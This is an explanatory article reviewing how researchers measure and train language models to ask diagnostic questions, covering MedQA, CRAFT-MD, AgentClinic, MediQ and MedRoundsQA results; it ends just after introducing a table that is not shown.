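# Measuring and training language models to ask better medical questions

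## Why answering a medical question differs from asking one

Large language models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, are AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text to answer questions and hold conversations. Many people already describe their symptoms to these systems, and developers market them for use in clinics. Researchers have measured their medical ability mainly with exam questions, which supply the relevant facts. Patients seldom lay out the facts this way, so a doctor has to ask for them. Increasingly, researchers are testing whether language models can do the same and trying to train models that do it better.

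One case is enough to see the difference. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, introduced MedQA, a collection of exam questions that has since become a standard medical test for language models. One of their examples, shortened and reworded, runs like this:

> A 27-year-old man comes to urgent care because urinating has hurt for three days. He has never had this before, has seen no blood and has no pelvic pain. He and his girlfriend always use condoms. When asked about travel, he mentions a trip to Cancun, where he had unprotected sex with a woman from a bar. He has well-controlled type 1 diabetes, and his mother has rheumatoid arthritis. He has no fever, rash or sores. His urine contains white blood cells but no blood or sugar, and a culture grows nothing. What is the most likely cause?

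The exam question has four answer choices: *Chlamydia trachomatis* (a sexually transmitted bacterium), lupus, tuberculosis and the bacterium that causes syphilis. Chlamydia is correct because the white cells suggest inflammation, the empty culture makes an ordinary bladder infection unlikely, and the patient could have been exposed during the night in Cancun.

Here is the same man as a clinic might first meet him:

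> A man of 27 comes to urgent care because urinating hurts. What is the most likely cause?

Nearly all the information that settled the case is now missing. The exam's writer had already gathered it for the candidates, but now someone has to order the urine tests and ask about sexual partners. That question has to cover more than the girlfriend, because asking about her alone would bring only the reassuring answer about condoms.

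### What an exam score measures

A short written patient case of this kind is called a vignette. In static question-answering, the model gets the vignette, the question and the answer options together and replies once. Its accuracy is the share of its answers that match the answer key. Jin and colleagues took their questions from medical board exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. The English part has 12,723 questions, including 1,273 in the test set. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. The best system in 2020 scored 36.7%.

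The best models now score close to the maximum on that test. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested fourteen models on it, and the two best, GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.7 Plus, scored 94.7%, compared with 87% for human experts. When they removed the answer options from MedQA and two similar question sets, the average accuracy of twelve models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and it fell most for the two models with special medical training.

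The answer options reveal a lot, as the shortened vignette shows. Anyone with a little medical knowledge who saw the four options could pick chlamydia without asking the man anything, because it is the only option that commonly causes painful urination in a 27-year-old.

Models may also have memorized the questions, which have been online for years. When Nananukul and Kejriwal showed the models only the answer options, the best ones could reconstruct about a quarter of the hidden questions. But for every model, the largest group of questions was those it answered correctly and could not reconstruct. Most of the score therefore seems to reflect real medical knowledge, though it is knowledge about cases that somebody else has already investigated.

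### What a consultation adds

An interactive benchmark gives the model being tested, called the doctor model, only part of the case, and the model must ask for the rest. The part it starts with, called the initial information, is usually the patient's age, sex and main complaint. This format requires four skills that the exam does not.

The doctor model has to notice that facts are missing. If it names chlamydia after reading two lines about a 27-year-old man, it may be right, but it has presented a guess as a diagnosis. It has to choose what to ask, because some questions are much more useful than others. A question about arthritis in the family would get a true answer but wouldn't affect the diagnosis. Some methods rank questions by expected information gain, which is how much a question should reduce uncertainty about the diagnosis on average. The model also has to decide when to stop.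 Stopping after the answer about condoms would be too early, but asking forty more questions would exhaust the patient. And it has to use the replies, so that a remark about Cancun late in the conversation overturns the impression left by an earlier answer.

Most interactive benchmarks still report one number, the accuracy of the final answer, and that number runs the four skills together. Let *s* be the share of cases in which the doctor model gathers enough facts to settle the answer, *a* its accuracy in those cases, and *g* its accuracy in the others, where it is guessing. Then

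accuracy = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *g*

Two models can get the same score for different reasons. For example, one hypothetical model gathers enough facts in 90% of cases, answers 70% of those correctly, and guesses correctly in 30% of the rest, so it scores 66%. Another gathers enough facts in only 50% of cases but answers 95% of those correctly. The answer options help it guess correctly in 37% of the rest, so it also scores 66%. The first model needs better medical reasoning and the second needs to get better at interviewing, but the score alone doesn't show this. Even *s*, the share of cases in which a model gathers enough facts, can be low for several reasons, because a model may fail to notice that information is missing, ask about the wrong things, or stop asking too soon.

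A common remedy is to also test the same model with the whole record, which measures its full-information accuracy. The difference between the two scores is how much accuracy the model loses by having to ask, but it does not identify which skill failed.

### Simulated patients, automatic graders and confidence

Thousands of test conversations with real patients would be slow, expensive and possibly dangerous, so researchers use a patient simulator. This is usually a second language model that answers the doctor model's questions from a case record. Its weakness is questions that the record does not cover. If the simulator denies having a symptom that the record does not mention, it invents a medical fact and gives a misleading answer to a good question.

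Free-text answers are hard to grade because a computer cannot simply match them against an answer key. Instead, an LLM judge, a language model that grades or compares outputs, decides whether, for example, two disease names mean the same thing. Judges do well on that narrow task. Nananukul and Kejriwal had a medical expert check 50 verdicts, and the expert agreed with 49. Even so, *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), a suite of 30 medical benchmarks, used two different judges for almost all its free-text tests to reduce the effect of any single judge's biases. Agreement about disease names is also weak evidence that a judge can recognise a good question.

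Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are correct. Calibration matters more in a consultation than in an exam because it affects when the model stops asking questions. A doctor model that stops at 90% confidence will stop too early if only 60% of its answers at that confidence are correct.

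### From vignettes to conversations

By 2023 a group led from Harvard and Stanford had begun to turn exam cases into interviews. The group published the result, CRAFT-MD, in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025 (Johri, Jeong and colleagues, *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*). By then, others had taken up the idea. *Evaluating large language models as agents in the clinic* proposed replacing exam questions with an AI version of the practical exams that medical students sit, AgentClinic built simulated clinics, and *MEDIQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) converted MedQA into an interactive benchmark.

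CRAFT-MD tested four models on 2,000 vignettes from twelve specialties, 1,800 of them from MedQA. The models, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and small versions of Mistral and LLaMA-2, are now several generations old. A patient simulator answered their questions in everyday language, and an LLM judge graded their free-text diagnoses. The design is useful because each model was given the same cases in four formats. In the first, the model read the whole vignette. In the second, it interviewed the simulator. In the third, it received only the patient's opening description and asked no questions. In the fourth, it interviewed the simulator and then received the conversation rewritten as a single paragraph.

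| Diagnostic accuracy (%), from Johri and colleagues | GPT-4, four options | GPT-4, no options | GPT-3.5, four options | GPT-3.5, no options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vignette | 82.0 | 48.6 | 65.7 | 37.5 |
| Conversation | 62.7 | 26.4 | 46.7 | 16.9 |
| Opening description only | 52.0 | 13.3 | 43.5 | 12.3 |
| Conversation rewritten as a summary | 66.9 | 27.2 | 50.7 | 17.4 |

With answer options shown, GPT-4 scored 19.3 points lower when it had to interview the simulated patient. Giving it a summary of the patient's replies recovered 4.2 of those points. The summary contains only what the patient revealed, so GPT-4 lost roughly that much by handling scattered replies badly. It lost most of the other 15 points or so because some facts never came up. GPT-4's questions still raised its score by 10.7 points over the opening description alone, and they doubled its accuracy when no options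 were shown. For Mistral, however, asking questions with the options shown lowered the score slightly, from 44.8% to 42.6%.

Dermatologists then read 180 of the conversations, 45 for each model, all about skin disease. GPT-4 had collected the complete relevant history in 71% of its conversations. An expert could name a single most likely diagnosis in only 53% of them, based on what the patient had said by the time GPT-4 stopped asking. GPT-4 seems to have stopped too early in nearly half the cases, though part of the shortfall came from the cases themselves, since the dermatologists thought that many of the public ones needed a photograph.

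The same caution applies to the column without options, because some vignettes fit several diseases when no list is given. Still, the dermatologists who worked through the skin vignettes scored 86% with options and 87% without, so removing the list did not lower their scores as it did the models'.

Johri and colleagues also checked their judge, which agreed with medical experts 93% of the time, and their simulator, which gave relevant and complete answers 94% of the time. The simulator failed mainly when the doctor model asked several questions at once. When asked about a symptom the vignette didn't mention, it sometimes said the patient didn't have it, which may have made the conversation scores too low. *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* applied the method to neurosurgical board questions, and accuracy also fell when conversations replaced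 vignettes.

*AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2024) supplemented the doctor model and patient simulator with a third language model that returns test results on request and a fourth that checks the diagnosis. The doctor model had to give a diagnosis within 20 exchanges. On 215 cases from the US medical licensing exam, Claude 3.5 Sonnet diagnosed 62.1% correctly, GPT-4 51.6% and Llama 2 only 4.5%. GPT-4o scored 34.2%, slightly below the older GPT-3.5, although it gets about 91% on MedQA itself, according to *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026). Across the seven models tested, which are also old now, MedQA accuracy only weakly predicted the interactive score.

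The AgentClinic score also depends on settings unrelated to the doctor model's medical ability. Cutting the limit from 20 exchanges to 10 lowered GPT-4's score from 52% to 25%. Using a weaker model as the patient lowered it from 52% to 48% or 46%, but with so few cases that drop could be due to chance. Three clinicians rated the dialogues for realism, giving the simulated doctor 6.2 out of 10 and the simulated patient 6.7. They complained that the patient was wordy and repeated questions back. Scores from two interactive tests are therefore comparable only if the tests use the same simulator and question limit.

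### Good at the end of a case, weaker at the start

A more recent study found a related weakness in newer models without using an interview. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, April 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The models received each case in stages. They first had to give a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the findings so far, then choose tests, name the final diagnosis and plan treatment.

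The team's summary measure, PrIME-LLM, plots a model's accuracy in five areas (those four and a miscellaneous one) on the spokes of a wheel, joins the points, and divides the area inside by the area for a perfect model. With accuracies *a*₁ to *a*₅ in order around the wheel, this comes to

score = (*a*₁*a*₂ + *a*₂*a*₃ + *a*₃*a*₄ + *a*₄*a*₅ + *a*₅*a*₁) / 5

The scores ran from 0.64 to 0.78, a wider spread than plain accuracy, which ran from 0.81 to 0.90. Much of the extra spread arises because every term in the score multiplies two accuracies, so a model with 0.9 in all areas scores 0.81 and a model with 0.8 scores 0.64. Rao and colleagues present the wider spread as a sign that the measure reveals differences that accuracy hides, but the two measures rank the models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

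Models failed most often at the differential diagnosis stage, in many cases on more than 80% of the questions, and least often at final diagnosis, where HealthDay (2026) reports failure rates below 40%. In a statement about the study, Rao said the models "struggle at the open-ended start of a case".

"Failure" is defined strictly here, though, because the questions ask for every correct item on a list and a response fails if it omits one or adds a wrong one. In the team's regression on accuracy, the gap between final and differential diagnosis is about 21 percentage points, which is large but much less dramatic. The researchers also left optional reasoning settings off, so the models may do better in ordinary use.

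Rao and colleagues conclude that the models settle on a single answer too early. The failure rates alone cannot establish this, because a list with too many diseases counts as a failure, as does one with too few. If they are right, this matters for interviewing, because a doctor model considering only one disease has no reason to ask the question that would distinguish it from another. Their study could not test this effect on questioning because the models did not request information. They received the history, examination and laboratory results in a fixed order, whatever they answered.

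## MediQ: exam questions turned into consultations

In MediQ, unlike in the study by Rao and colleagues, what the doctor model learns depends on what it asks. Li and colleagues, a team led from the University of Washington, presented this interactive benchmark at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2024, and researchers were still testing new methods on it in October 2026. The doctor model judges its own confidence before each move, so researchers can study its decision to keep asking separately from its choice of question.

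### From exam question to interview

To build MediQ, Li and colleagues split each patient record in two. The doctor model starts with the initial information, and only the patient simulator has the rest. The exam question and its answer options stay visible throughout. The team converted MedQA this way into iMedQA, which keeps its 1,273 test cases, and 140 dermatology cases from CRAFT-MD into iCRAFT-MD. Of the dermatology cases, 100 came from an online question bank and clinicians wrote the other 40.

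The conference slides by Li and colleagues include this case, shortened and reworded here:

> A 27-year-old woman comes for a prenatal visit nine weeks into her first pregnancy. She is vegetarian and moved from Nepal seven years ago. She does not smoke, drink or use drugs. Her hemoglobin is 10.2 g/dL. Her blood has 5.5 million red cells per cubic millimeter. The cells have an average volume of 65 cubic micrometers, and their sizes vary by a normal amount. What is the most likely cause of her anemia?

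The options are vitamin B12 deficiency, anemia of pregnancy, iron deficiency and thalassemia trait, an inherited and usually mild blood condition. The patient's blood count points to thalassemia trait, because her red cells are very small but numerous and even in size, while iron deficiency usually leaves fewer cells, of uneven size. The doctor model starts with only the first sentence, the question and the options. With only that information, iron deficiency looks like a good guess for a pregnant woman, and a question about her diet would make it look even more likely.

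The paper also states the task in symbols. Let *K* = {*k*₀, *k*₁, …, *k*ₙ} be the patient record, cut into separate facts, where *k*₀ is the initial information. At turn *t* the doctor model asks a question *q*ₜ, and the simulator replies with *r*ₜ, a set of facts from *K* that may be empty. The doctor model's knowledge then grows from *K*ₜ₋₁ to

*K*ₜ = *K*ₜ₋₁ ∪ *r*ₜ

Some subset *K*\* of the record contains the facts needed to answer the exam question. The doctor model should keep asking questions until *K*ₜ includes all of *K*\*, and then answer. For the pregnant woman, *K*\* would contain the blood count but not her smoking history.

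Li and colleagues use *K*\* to define the goal but not to score models, because they did not mark which facts belong to it. They score a doctor model by the accuracy of its final answer and the number of questions it asked. A model that guesses thalassemia trait at once therefore gets the same credit for accuracy as one that asks for the blood count first. MT-InfoSeek, a later benchmark, checks how many cases can be solved from the initial information alone.

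### A patient simulator that picks facts from a list

Li and colleagues compared three simulators before they tested any doctor model. All three ran on GPT-3.5.

| Simulator | How it produces a reply | Factuality | Relevance | Preferred by human readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Reads the record and the question, with no further instructions | 55.9 | 75.5 | 36.1% |
| Instruct | Has instructions to use only the record and to refuse if it holds no answer | 62.8 | 78.6 | 37.4% |
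| Fact-Select | Breaks the record into single facts and picks at most two that answer the question, or refuses | 89.1 | 79.9 | 63.8% |

Factuality is the share of statements in a simulator's replies that match a fact in the record. To measure it, the team collected questions that various doctor models had asked in 1,272 cases and broke each simulator's replies into single statements. A program then converted sentences into lists of numbers, giving similar lists to sentences with similar meanings. A similarity of at least 0.8 counted as a match.

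To test relevance, MediQ turned each fact in a record into a question that the fact would answer, put that question to the simulator, and measured how closely the reply matched the original fact.

Fact-Select's lead in factuality probably overstates how much more truthful its replies are. It copies sentences from a list of facts, and replies that resemble those sentences score higher. Direct often replied with a bare "Yes", which may be true but matches nothing in the record. Direct also made serious errors, such as replying that a patient had started taking insulin the week before when the record listed no medications. Instruct once answered a question about bruising by advising the doctor to ask about bruising.

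Human readers also preferred Fact-Select. They compared pairs of replies to 500 questions, and the last column of the table gives each simulator's win rate, excluding ties. However, their instructions were to mark down yes-or-no replies, so part of this advantage also comes from format.

The relevance test includes only questions that the record can answer, but doctor models often ask about things it does not cover. In those cases, CRAFT-MD's simulator sometimes denied the symptom, while Fact-Select gives a fixed reply: "The patient cannot answer this question, please do not ask this question again." This avoids false denials, but if the record does not mention fever, a sensible question about fever gets the same reply as a pointless one.

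Fact-Select's replies also don't sound like a patient's. They are in the third person and in clinical language, such as "Patient denies thoughts of suicide or death", so the doctor model never has to interpret a layperson's description. In the pregnant woman's case, the replies would include the average volume of her red cells. Li and colleagues also built a version that replies in the first person, but they used Fact-Select for their main results.

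### The doctor model's five steps

The full version of the doctor model works through five modules, each of which researchers can replace separately.

1. **Initial assessment.** The model writes a paragraph about the patient, the answer options and the information that seems to be missing. It does this once, and the paragraph stays in the conversation.
2. **Abstention.** The model judges whether it is confident enough to answer. If it is, it goes straight to step 5.
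3. **Question generation.** The model asks about one thing only. The prompt tells it to choose the missing fact that would help most and not to repeat itself.
4. **Information integration.** A simple program adds the question and the reply to a log, without using a language model. The process then returns to step 2.
5. **Decision.** The model picks one of the answer options.

In MediQ, a model abstains when its confidence is too low to answer, and asks another question instead. Li and colleagues tried several ways to measure that confidence. In the numerical version, the model gives a probability between 0 and 1 and keeps asking questions until the number passes a threshold. In the binary version, it says only yes or no to whether it is confident enough to answer. A third version uses a five-point scale with a written definition for each point. "Very Confident" requires enough evidence to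 rule out every other option, while "Very Unconfident" means an answer would be close to a random guess.

Rationale generation and self-consistency can be added to any of these. With rationale generation, the model gives a one-sentence reason before its rating. With self-consistency, it answers the same confidence prompt several times, and the program takes the average, or the majority for yes-or-no answers.

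The baseline setup, called Basic, is much simpler and has no separate confidence rating. After the initial assessment, a single prompt instructs the model to answer if it is confident and otherwise to ask a question.

### One case over two turns

The paper's appendix illustrates these steps with another case. A 40-year-old woman has had trouble falling asleep, a poor appetite and tiredness for six weeks. The exam question asks for the best treatment, and the options are diazepam, paroxetine, zolpidem and trazodone. The doctor model starts with only this information, so *K*₀ holds just her age, sex and those complaints.

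In the sample output, the initial assessment already suggests depression and favors paroxetine or trazodone, the two antidepressants, even though the prompt instructed the model not to give an answer at this stage.

On the first turn, the doctor model is not confident enough to answer, so it asks what time she usually goes to bed. Fact-Select has split the rest of her record into ten facts, and it picks the one stating that she goes to bed early but cannot fall asleep. *K*₁ now includes that fact, but only her early bedtime is new, because the doctor model was given her insomnia at the start.

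The appendix prints only one question for this case, so this second turn is invented. Suppose the doctor model asks whether her mood or her interest in work has changed. Fact-Select could return the facts that she feels increasingly irritable and hopeless and that her concentration and interest at work have declined. With these in *K*₂, the case for depression is much stronger. If the model had asked whether she snores, it would have received the fixed refusal, and *K*₂ would have been the same as *K*₁.

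The doctor model then rates its confidence again and answers if the rating is high enough. The final choice in the appendix is trazodone, an antidepressant that also makes people sleepy.

### Accuracy with and without questions

Li and colleagues tested four doctor models under five conditions. In three, the model could not ask questions and received the full patient record, only the initial information, or just the exam question and its options, with no patient information. In the other two, it could ask questions, using either the Basic setup or the best abstention method, which combined the five-point scale, a written reason and three repeated ratings.

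The last column below shows what share of the gap between the initial-information score and the full-information accuracy the best method closed, calculated from the scores Li and colleagues reported. A negative number means the model did better without asking questions.

| Accuracy (%) | Full record | Initial information | No information | Basic: may ask | Best abstention | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
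| **iMedQA** | | | | | | |
| Llama-3-8B | 68.1 | 52.0 | 40.4 | 33.0 | 45.8 | −39% |
| Llama-3-70B | 84.7 | 58.5 | 46.3 | 55.1 | 60.9 | 9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 55.8 | 45.6 | 36.7 | 42.2 | 50.2 | 45% |
| GPT-4 | 79.7 | 54.5 | 42.2 | 55.4 | 66.1 | 46% |
| **iCRAFT-MD** | | | | | | |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.4 | 51.4 | 29.3 | 42.9 | 50.0 | −6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 82.1 | 60.7 | 52.9 | 62.1 | 72.1 | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 | 82.1 | 53.6 | 29.3 | 45.0 | 59.3 | 20% |
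| GPT-4 | 91.4 | 67.9 | 43.6 | 73.6 | 84.3 | 70% |

These scores are dated because all four models are several generations old. The team ran the two Llama models in compressed form to save memory. Each score has a standard error, a measure of chance variation, of up to 1.4 points on iMedQA and 4.2 points on the much smaller iCRAFT-MD.

GPT-4 scored 25.2 points lower on iMedQA with only the initial information than with the full record, so the missing facts matter. But the models also did better than random guessing when they saw only the question and answer options, without any patient information. Llama-3-70B answered 52.9% of the dermatology cases correctly this way. The models could have memorized some of the questions, and the options could also have hinted at the answers.

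Li and colleagues suspected that a model without enough facts picks whichever option is most common in general. They had GPT-3.5 name the most common option for each case, and that option was correct only 33.7% of the time. GPT-3.5's answers matched that option in 50.0% of cases with no patient information, 40.2% with the initial information and 43.4% with the full record. The paper calls this a decreasing pattern, although the rate rose between the initial information and the full record. The results are consistent with GPT-3.5 falling back on common answers when it has no patient information, but they do not show that each added fact makes this less likely.

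### Why permission to ask lowered some scores

The paper's most quoted result is that models did worse when they could ask questions than when they had to answer immediately from the same initial information. It reports an average drop of 11.3%, relative to the score without questions. For example, GPT-3.5 fell from 45.6% to 42.2% on iMedQA, a drop of 3.4 percentage points, or about 7.5% in relative terms.

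The table does not quite reproduce the average. Its four iMedQA rows give a mean relative drop of about 12%, and all eight rows give about 9%. More importantly, the average hides large differences between models. GPT-4's score rose on both tests, though by less than a point on iMedQA, and Llama-3-70B's rose slightly on iCRAFT-MD. Llama-3-8B lost 19 points on iMedQA, a relative drop of 37%, and scored lower than it had with no patient information. Without that model, the mean relative drop on iMedQA would be about 4%. The claim that letting language models ask questions makes them worse therefore depends heavily on Llama-3-8B, the smallest model tested.

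For GPT-3.5, at least, the fall was not due to chance. The team tested the model on iCRAFT-MD five times, and the Basic score was lower than the initial-information score every time.

In the Basic setup, each model answered most cases without asking any questions. This looks like premature stopping, which means answering before gathering enough facts to settle the answer. It also makes the 19-point loss harder to explain, because in those cases Llama-3-8B had the same patient information as in the condition without questions. If its accuracy there stayed the same, its accuracy in the other cases, which were fewer than half, would have had to fall by more than 38 points to account for the loss, probably to well below random guessing. Some of the loss therefore probably came from the prompt, which makes the model choose between asking and answering. Li and colleagues tried other prompt wordings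 and found only modest effects, but mainly with older Llama-2 models, in tests without any questioning.

To find what lowered accuracy in the conversations that did take place, the team edited GPT-3.5's iMedQA logs and had it answer again. Some of its questions had no answer in the record, and some repeated earlier questions, often because the first attempt had been refused. Removing either kind raised accuracy by about 2 percentage points. Removing both helped no more than removing one, probably because the two kinds largely overlapped.

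The dialogue format also lowered accuracy. The team rewrote the log as a paragraph, keeping the patient's answers and dropping the doctor's questions. Where the simulator had refused to answer, they wrote that the information was unavailable. With these changes and repeated questions removed, accuracy rose 5.7 points above Basic, to about 47.9%, which is 2.3 points better than answering immediately from the initial information.

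GPT-3.5's questions had therefore brought in useful facts, but it lost the benefit by handling the conversation badly, as GPT-4 did to some extent in CRAFT-MD. Rewriting the log would be easy to add to a working system, but it cannot supply facts the model never asked about. Even with the rewritten log, GPT-3.5 scored about 8 points below its full-information accuracy.

### How much the best abstention method recovered

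The confidence formats differed little on their own, and having the model give a written reason improved each of them. Repeating the rating lowered accuracy when the model gave no reason and generally helped only when it did. The slides by Li and colleagues list a confidence threshold of 90% for the best combination.

That combination raised accuracy above Basic for all four models in the table on both tests. Two older models not in the table, Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B, scored lower with it than with Basic on iCRAFT-MD, although the test is small enough that chance could explain this. Llama-3-8B gained a lot over Basic but still scored lower than it did without asking questions, so not asking any was the safest policy for that model.

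Most of the paper's headline percentages are relative, and they differ somewhat from those calculated from its table. For GPT-3.5 on iMedQA, the best method scored 8.0 percentage points above Basic, a relative gain of 19.0% (22.3% in the paper). It scored 4.6 points above answering from the initial information, a relative gain of 10.1% (12.1% in the paper), and 5.6 points below the full-information score, a relative shortfall of 10.0% (10.3% in the paper). The figures 2, 5.7 and 2.3 in the error analysis are percentage points.

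The paper also reports that its best system closed 51.2% of the gap between the initial-information and full-information scores. The table gives a lower figure for GPT-3.5 on iMedQA:

(50.2 − 45.6) / (55.8 − 45.6) = 4.6 / 10.2 ≈ 45%

The paper does not explain the difference, but a score of 50.8% instead of 50.2% would produce its figure. That change is smaller than the standard error of a single score, so the two results are compatible. The example also shows that this measure is unstable when the gap is only about 10 points.

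Comparing models by the share of the gap closed can also mislead. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closed almost the same share on iMedQA (45% and 46%), but GPT-4 gained 11.6 points from asking questions, while GPT-3.5 gained 4.6. GPT-3.5's gap was small because it answered only 55.8% of the cases correctly even when given every fact.

### When to ask and what to ask

A higher confidence threshold makes the doctor model ask more questions. In MediQ's normal setup, it could also change what the model asks, because the question-writing step has access to the confidence rating and the reason for it. Li and colleagues ran two experiments with GPT-3.5 on iMedQA to separate these effects.

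In the first experiment, the team hid the confidence rating and the reason from the question-writing step, so all versions of the doctor model generated questions in the same way and differed only in when they stopped. As the confidence threshold rose, conversations became longer and accuracy increased. The team also tried having the model ask every patient the same number of questions. Asking more helped up to a point, after which accuracy fell. With a stopping rule based on confidence, the model can stop early on an easy case and ask more questions on a hard one.

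In this experiment, writing a reason did not help the model decide when to stop asking questions. Versions with and without reasons performed about equally well for the same number of questions. This is a little surprising, because reasons made the confidence ratings more cautious and better calibrated, reducing their average calibration error from 2.9 to 2.1. That improvement was apparently not enough to improve the model's timing.

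In the second experiment, the team included the confidence rating in the question-writing step again. Accuracy rose, most of all when the model had given a reason for the rating and repeated the rating. In one example, the model wrote that the patient had listed current medications but hadn't mentioned any history of liver disease or allergies. It rated itself "Somewhat Unconfident" and then asked about yellow skin or eyes, abdominal pain and dark urine, which can be signs of a liver problem. Stating what was missing seems to have led the model to a more useful question, though it asked about several things after the prompt had told it to ask about only one at a time.

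The two experiments suggest that the confidence threshold mainly affects how long the interview lasts, while the written reason mainly improves the questions. The improvement in the questions is inferred from final accuracy, since nobody rated the questions themselves.

The benefit of asking also varied by subject. The largest gain the paper describes was in ophthalmology, where accuracy rose from 18.2% to 45.5%. Those percentages fit two and five correct answers out of eleven, so the sample may be tiny. On the more clinical parts of the US licensing exam, accuracy rose from 43.4% to 48.3%. In family medicine and psychiatry, the extra conversation sometimes confused the model.

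### The benchmark's limits

Li and colleagues name three limits of their work. First, MediQ uses only multiple-choice questions. A doctor model given four possible causes of anemia can ask questions to tell them apart, but a real doctor has to think of the causes first. Second, the team knew of only two datasets with records detailed enough to support a diagnosis, and both consist of exam-style cases. Third, the patient simulator runs on a paid model, and the team recommends building an open one.

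Exam records also mix what a patient could say with what only an examination or a laboratory could reveal, and Fact-Select returns either kind of fact in response to a single question. In the anemia case, the decisive step in practice would be to order a blood count, but MediQ treats that as a question to the patient, with no cost, delay or risk. A high score is therefore evidence that a model knows which facts it needs, but weaker evidence that it could interview a person. Li and colleagues describe the system as a research prototype and warn against using it with real patients.

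### Scores from 2025 and 2026

Later systems score higher on the same cases. In *GraphMed-LT*, Meng, Meng and colleagues (2025) trained a doctor model to organize the patient's replies instead of just rereading the conversation. Their system turns each reply into short statements that link two things, such as a patient and a symptom, and adds related medical knowledge from a database. It joins these statements into a growing network and gives the doctor model a compressed version. This addresses models' poor use of scattered replies, which Li and colleagues found when they rewrote conversations as paragraphs.

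With this method, Llama-3-70B scored 72.7% on iMedQA and 78.0% on iCRAFT-MD, compared with 60.9% and 72.1% for MediQ's own best method. But Meng and colleagues trained their system on more than 10,000 iMedQA training cases and rewarded only correct final answers, so the higher scores could reflect better answering as well as better questioning.

They did measure one aspect of the questions directly, the share that the patient simulator could answer. With Qwen-2.5-72B as the doctor model, that share was 60.4% on iMedQA, 4.4 points above the best competing method. The remaining questions, about four in ten, were about something the record did not contain. They could still be good questions, because an exam writer leaves out many things that a doctor might reasonably ask about.

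*LLM-Guided Evolution for Medical Decision Pipelines* (Sviridov, Oskin and colleagues, 2026) left the doctor models unchanged and searched for better rules about when to ask and when to stop. A second language model repeatedly rewrote the program that controls the interview, and the search kept versions that scored well on iMedQA training cases at various levels of cost. The doctor model could ask at most eight questions per case.

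The search found different rules for different models. For Llama-3-8B, the program samples several answers and stops only when a large majority agree. For Llama-3-70B, it favors questions about details such as symptom onset, severity and family history. The version for Qwen-3.5-27B keeps track of the evidence for each answer option and can ask about the one with the least support.

| iMedQA results | Doctor model | Patient simulator | Accuracy (%) |
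|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, best abstention | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 66.1 |
| Meng and colleagues | Llama-3-70B | Qwen-2.5-72B | 72.7 |
| Meng and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-72B | Qwen-2.5-72B | 73.0 |
| Sviridov and colleagues, numerical threshold | Qwen-3.5-27B | GPT-3.5 | 71.1 |
| Sviridov and colleagues, evolved program | Qwen-3.5-27B | GPT-3.5 | 73.6 |
| Sviridov and colleagues, numerical threshold | Gemma-4-31B | GPT-3.5 | 76.4 |
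| Sviridov and colleagues, evolved program | Gemma-4-31B | GPT-3.5 | 75.6 |

The newer models did well even with one of MediQ's original methods, a simple numerical confidence threshold. Gemma-4-31B scored 76.4% with it, about 10 points more than GPT-4 scored with the best method of 2024. Much of the progress since then seems to come from better models rather than better rules for asking questions. The 2026 models in the table are mid-sized and open-weight, so their scores do not show what the strongest systems of that year could do.

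The evolved programs mainly shortened the doctor model's output. For Gemma-4-31B, the program cut average output from 1,412 tokens per case to 104, while accuracy fell by less than a point. Tokens are the short pieces of text that language models read and write, and 104 tokens are enough for only a few short questions. Either the model had become very efficient at asking questions or it could answer many of these cases with little information, and accuracy alone doesn't show which.

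Comparisons between the studies need care because the patient simulators differ. Sviridov and colleagues kept GPT-3.5 to keep their results comparable with the original ones, while Meng and colleagues switched to Qwen-2.5-72B. Yet three of the four Llama-3 scores that Meng and colleagues list for MediQ's method on these two tests match the 2024 scores to the decimal. A new run with a different simulator would be unlikely to produce the same scores, so they may come from the original paper.

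Researchers also use MediQ to test training methods, such as ALFA, which trains models to ask better questions. Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, trained models on the guessing game Twenty Questions, rewarding the questions expected to reduce uncertainty the most. They report that the skill carried over to MediQ, which suggests that some of the ability to choose a useful question is general. MediQ's patients are exam cases played by a language model, although Kriz and colleagues call the benchmark "real-world".

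## MedRoundsQA: the same cases answered at once and by interview

*MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, September 2026) is a benchmark that, unlike MediQ, shows the doctor model no answer options. Fifteen models diagnosed 1,387 cases in their own words, once from the complete record and once by interviewing a simulated patient. Both tests use the same record of each case, so differences in case difficulty cannot explain the gap between the two scores.

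### One record, two tests

Of the cases, 646 come from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, 449 from MedMCQA, a collection of medical entrance-exam questions, and 292 from MedQA. GPT-4o copied each case into a form with 24 slots, such as the main symptom, when it began, past illnesses, tobacco use and examination findings. Three resident physicians then corrected the forms against the original text. A slot stays empty if the case doesn't include that information.

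One of the records, shortened and reworded, runs like this:

> A 55-year-old man has become increasingly breathless over the past few years and has a dry cough. He smokes a pack and a half a day and drinks about four beers. His legs are swollen and his chest is barrel-shaped. He wheezes and takes a long time to breathe out. An X-ray shows overinflated lungs and a flattened diaphragm.

The diagnosis is emphysema. In the single-turn test, the model reads everything except the diagnosis. In the interview, the language model DeepSeek-Chat plays the patient and answers from the record. The doctor model has up to 20 turns and must finish with a one-line provisional diagnosis.

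The doctor model's instructions include the examination and test findings, so in this case it already has the X-ray result and the wheezing when the interview begins. The instructions leave out the man's age, his complaint and his smoking. This is almost the reverse of MediQ, where the doctor model starts with the complaint and has to ask for the test results.

### A fall of 13 to 39 points

Every model did much worse in the interview. The table shows six of the fifteen.

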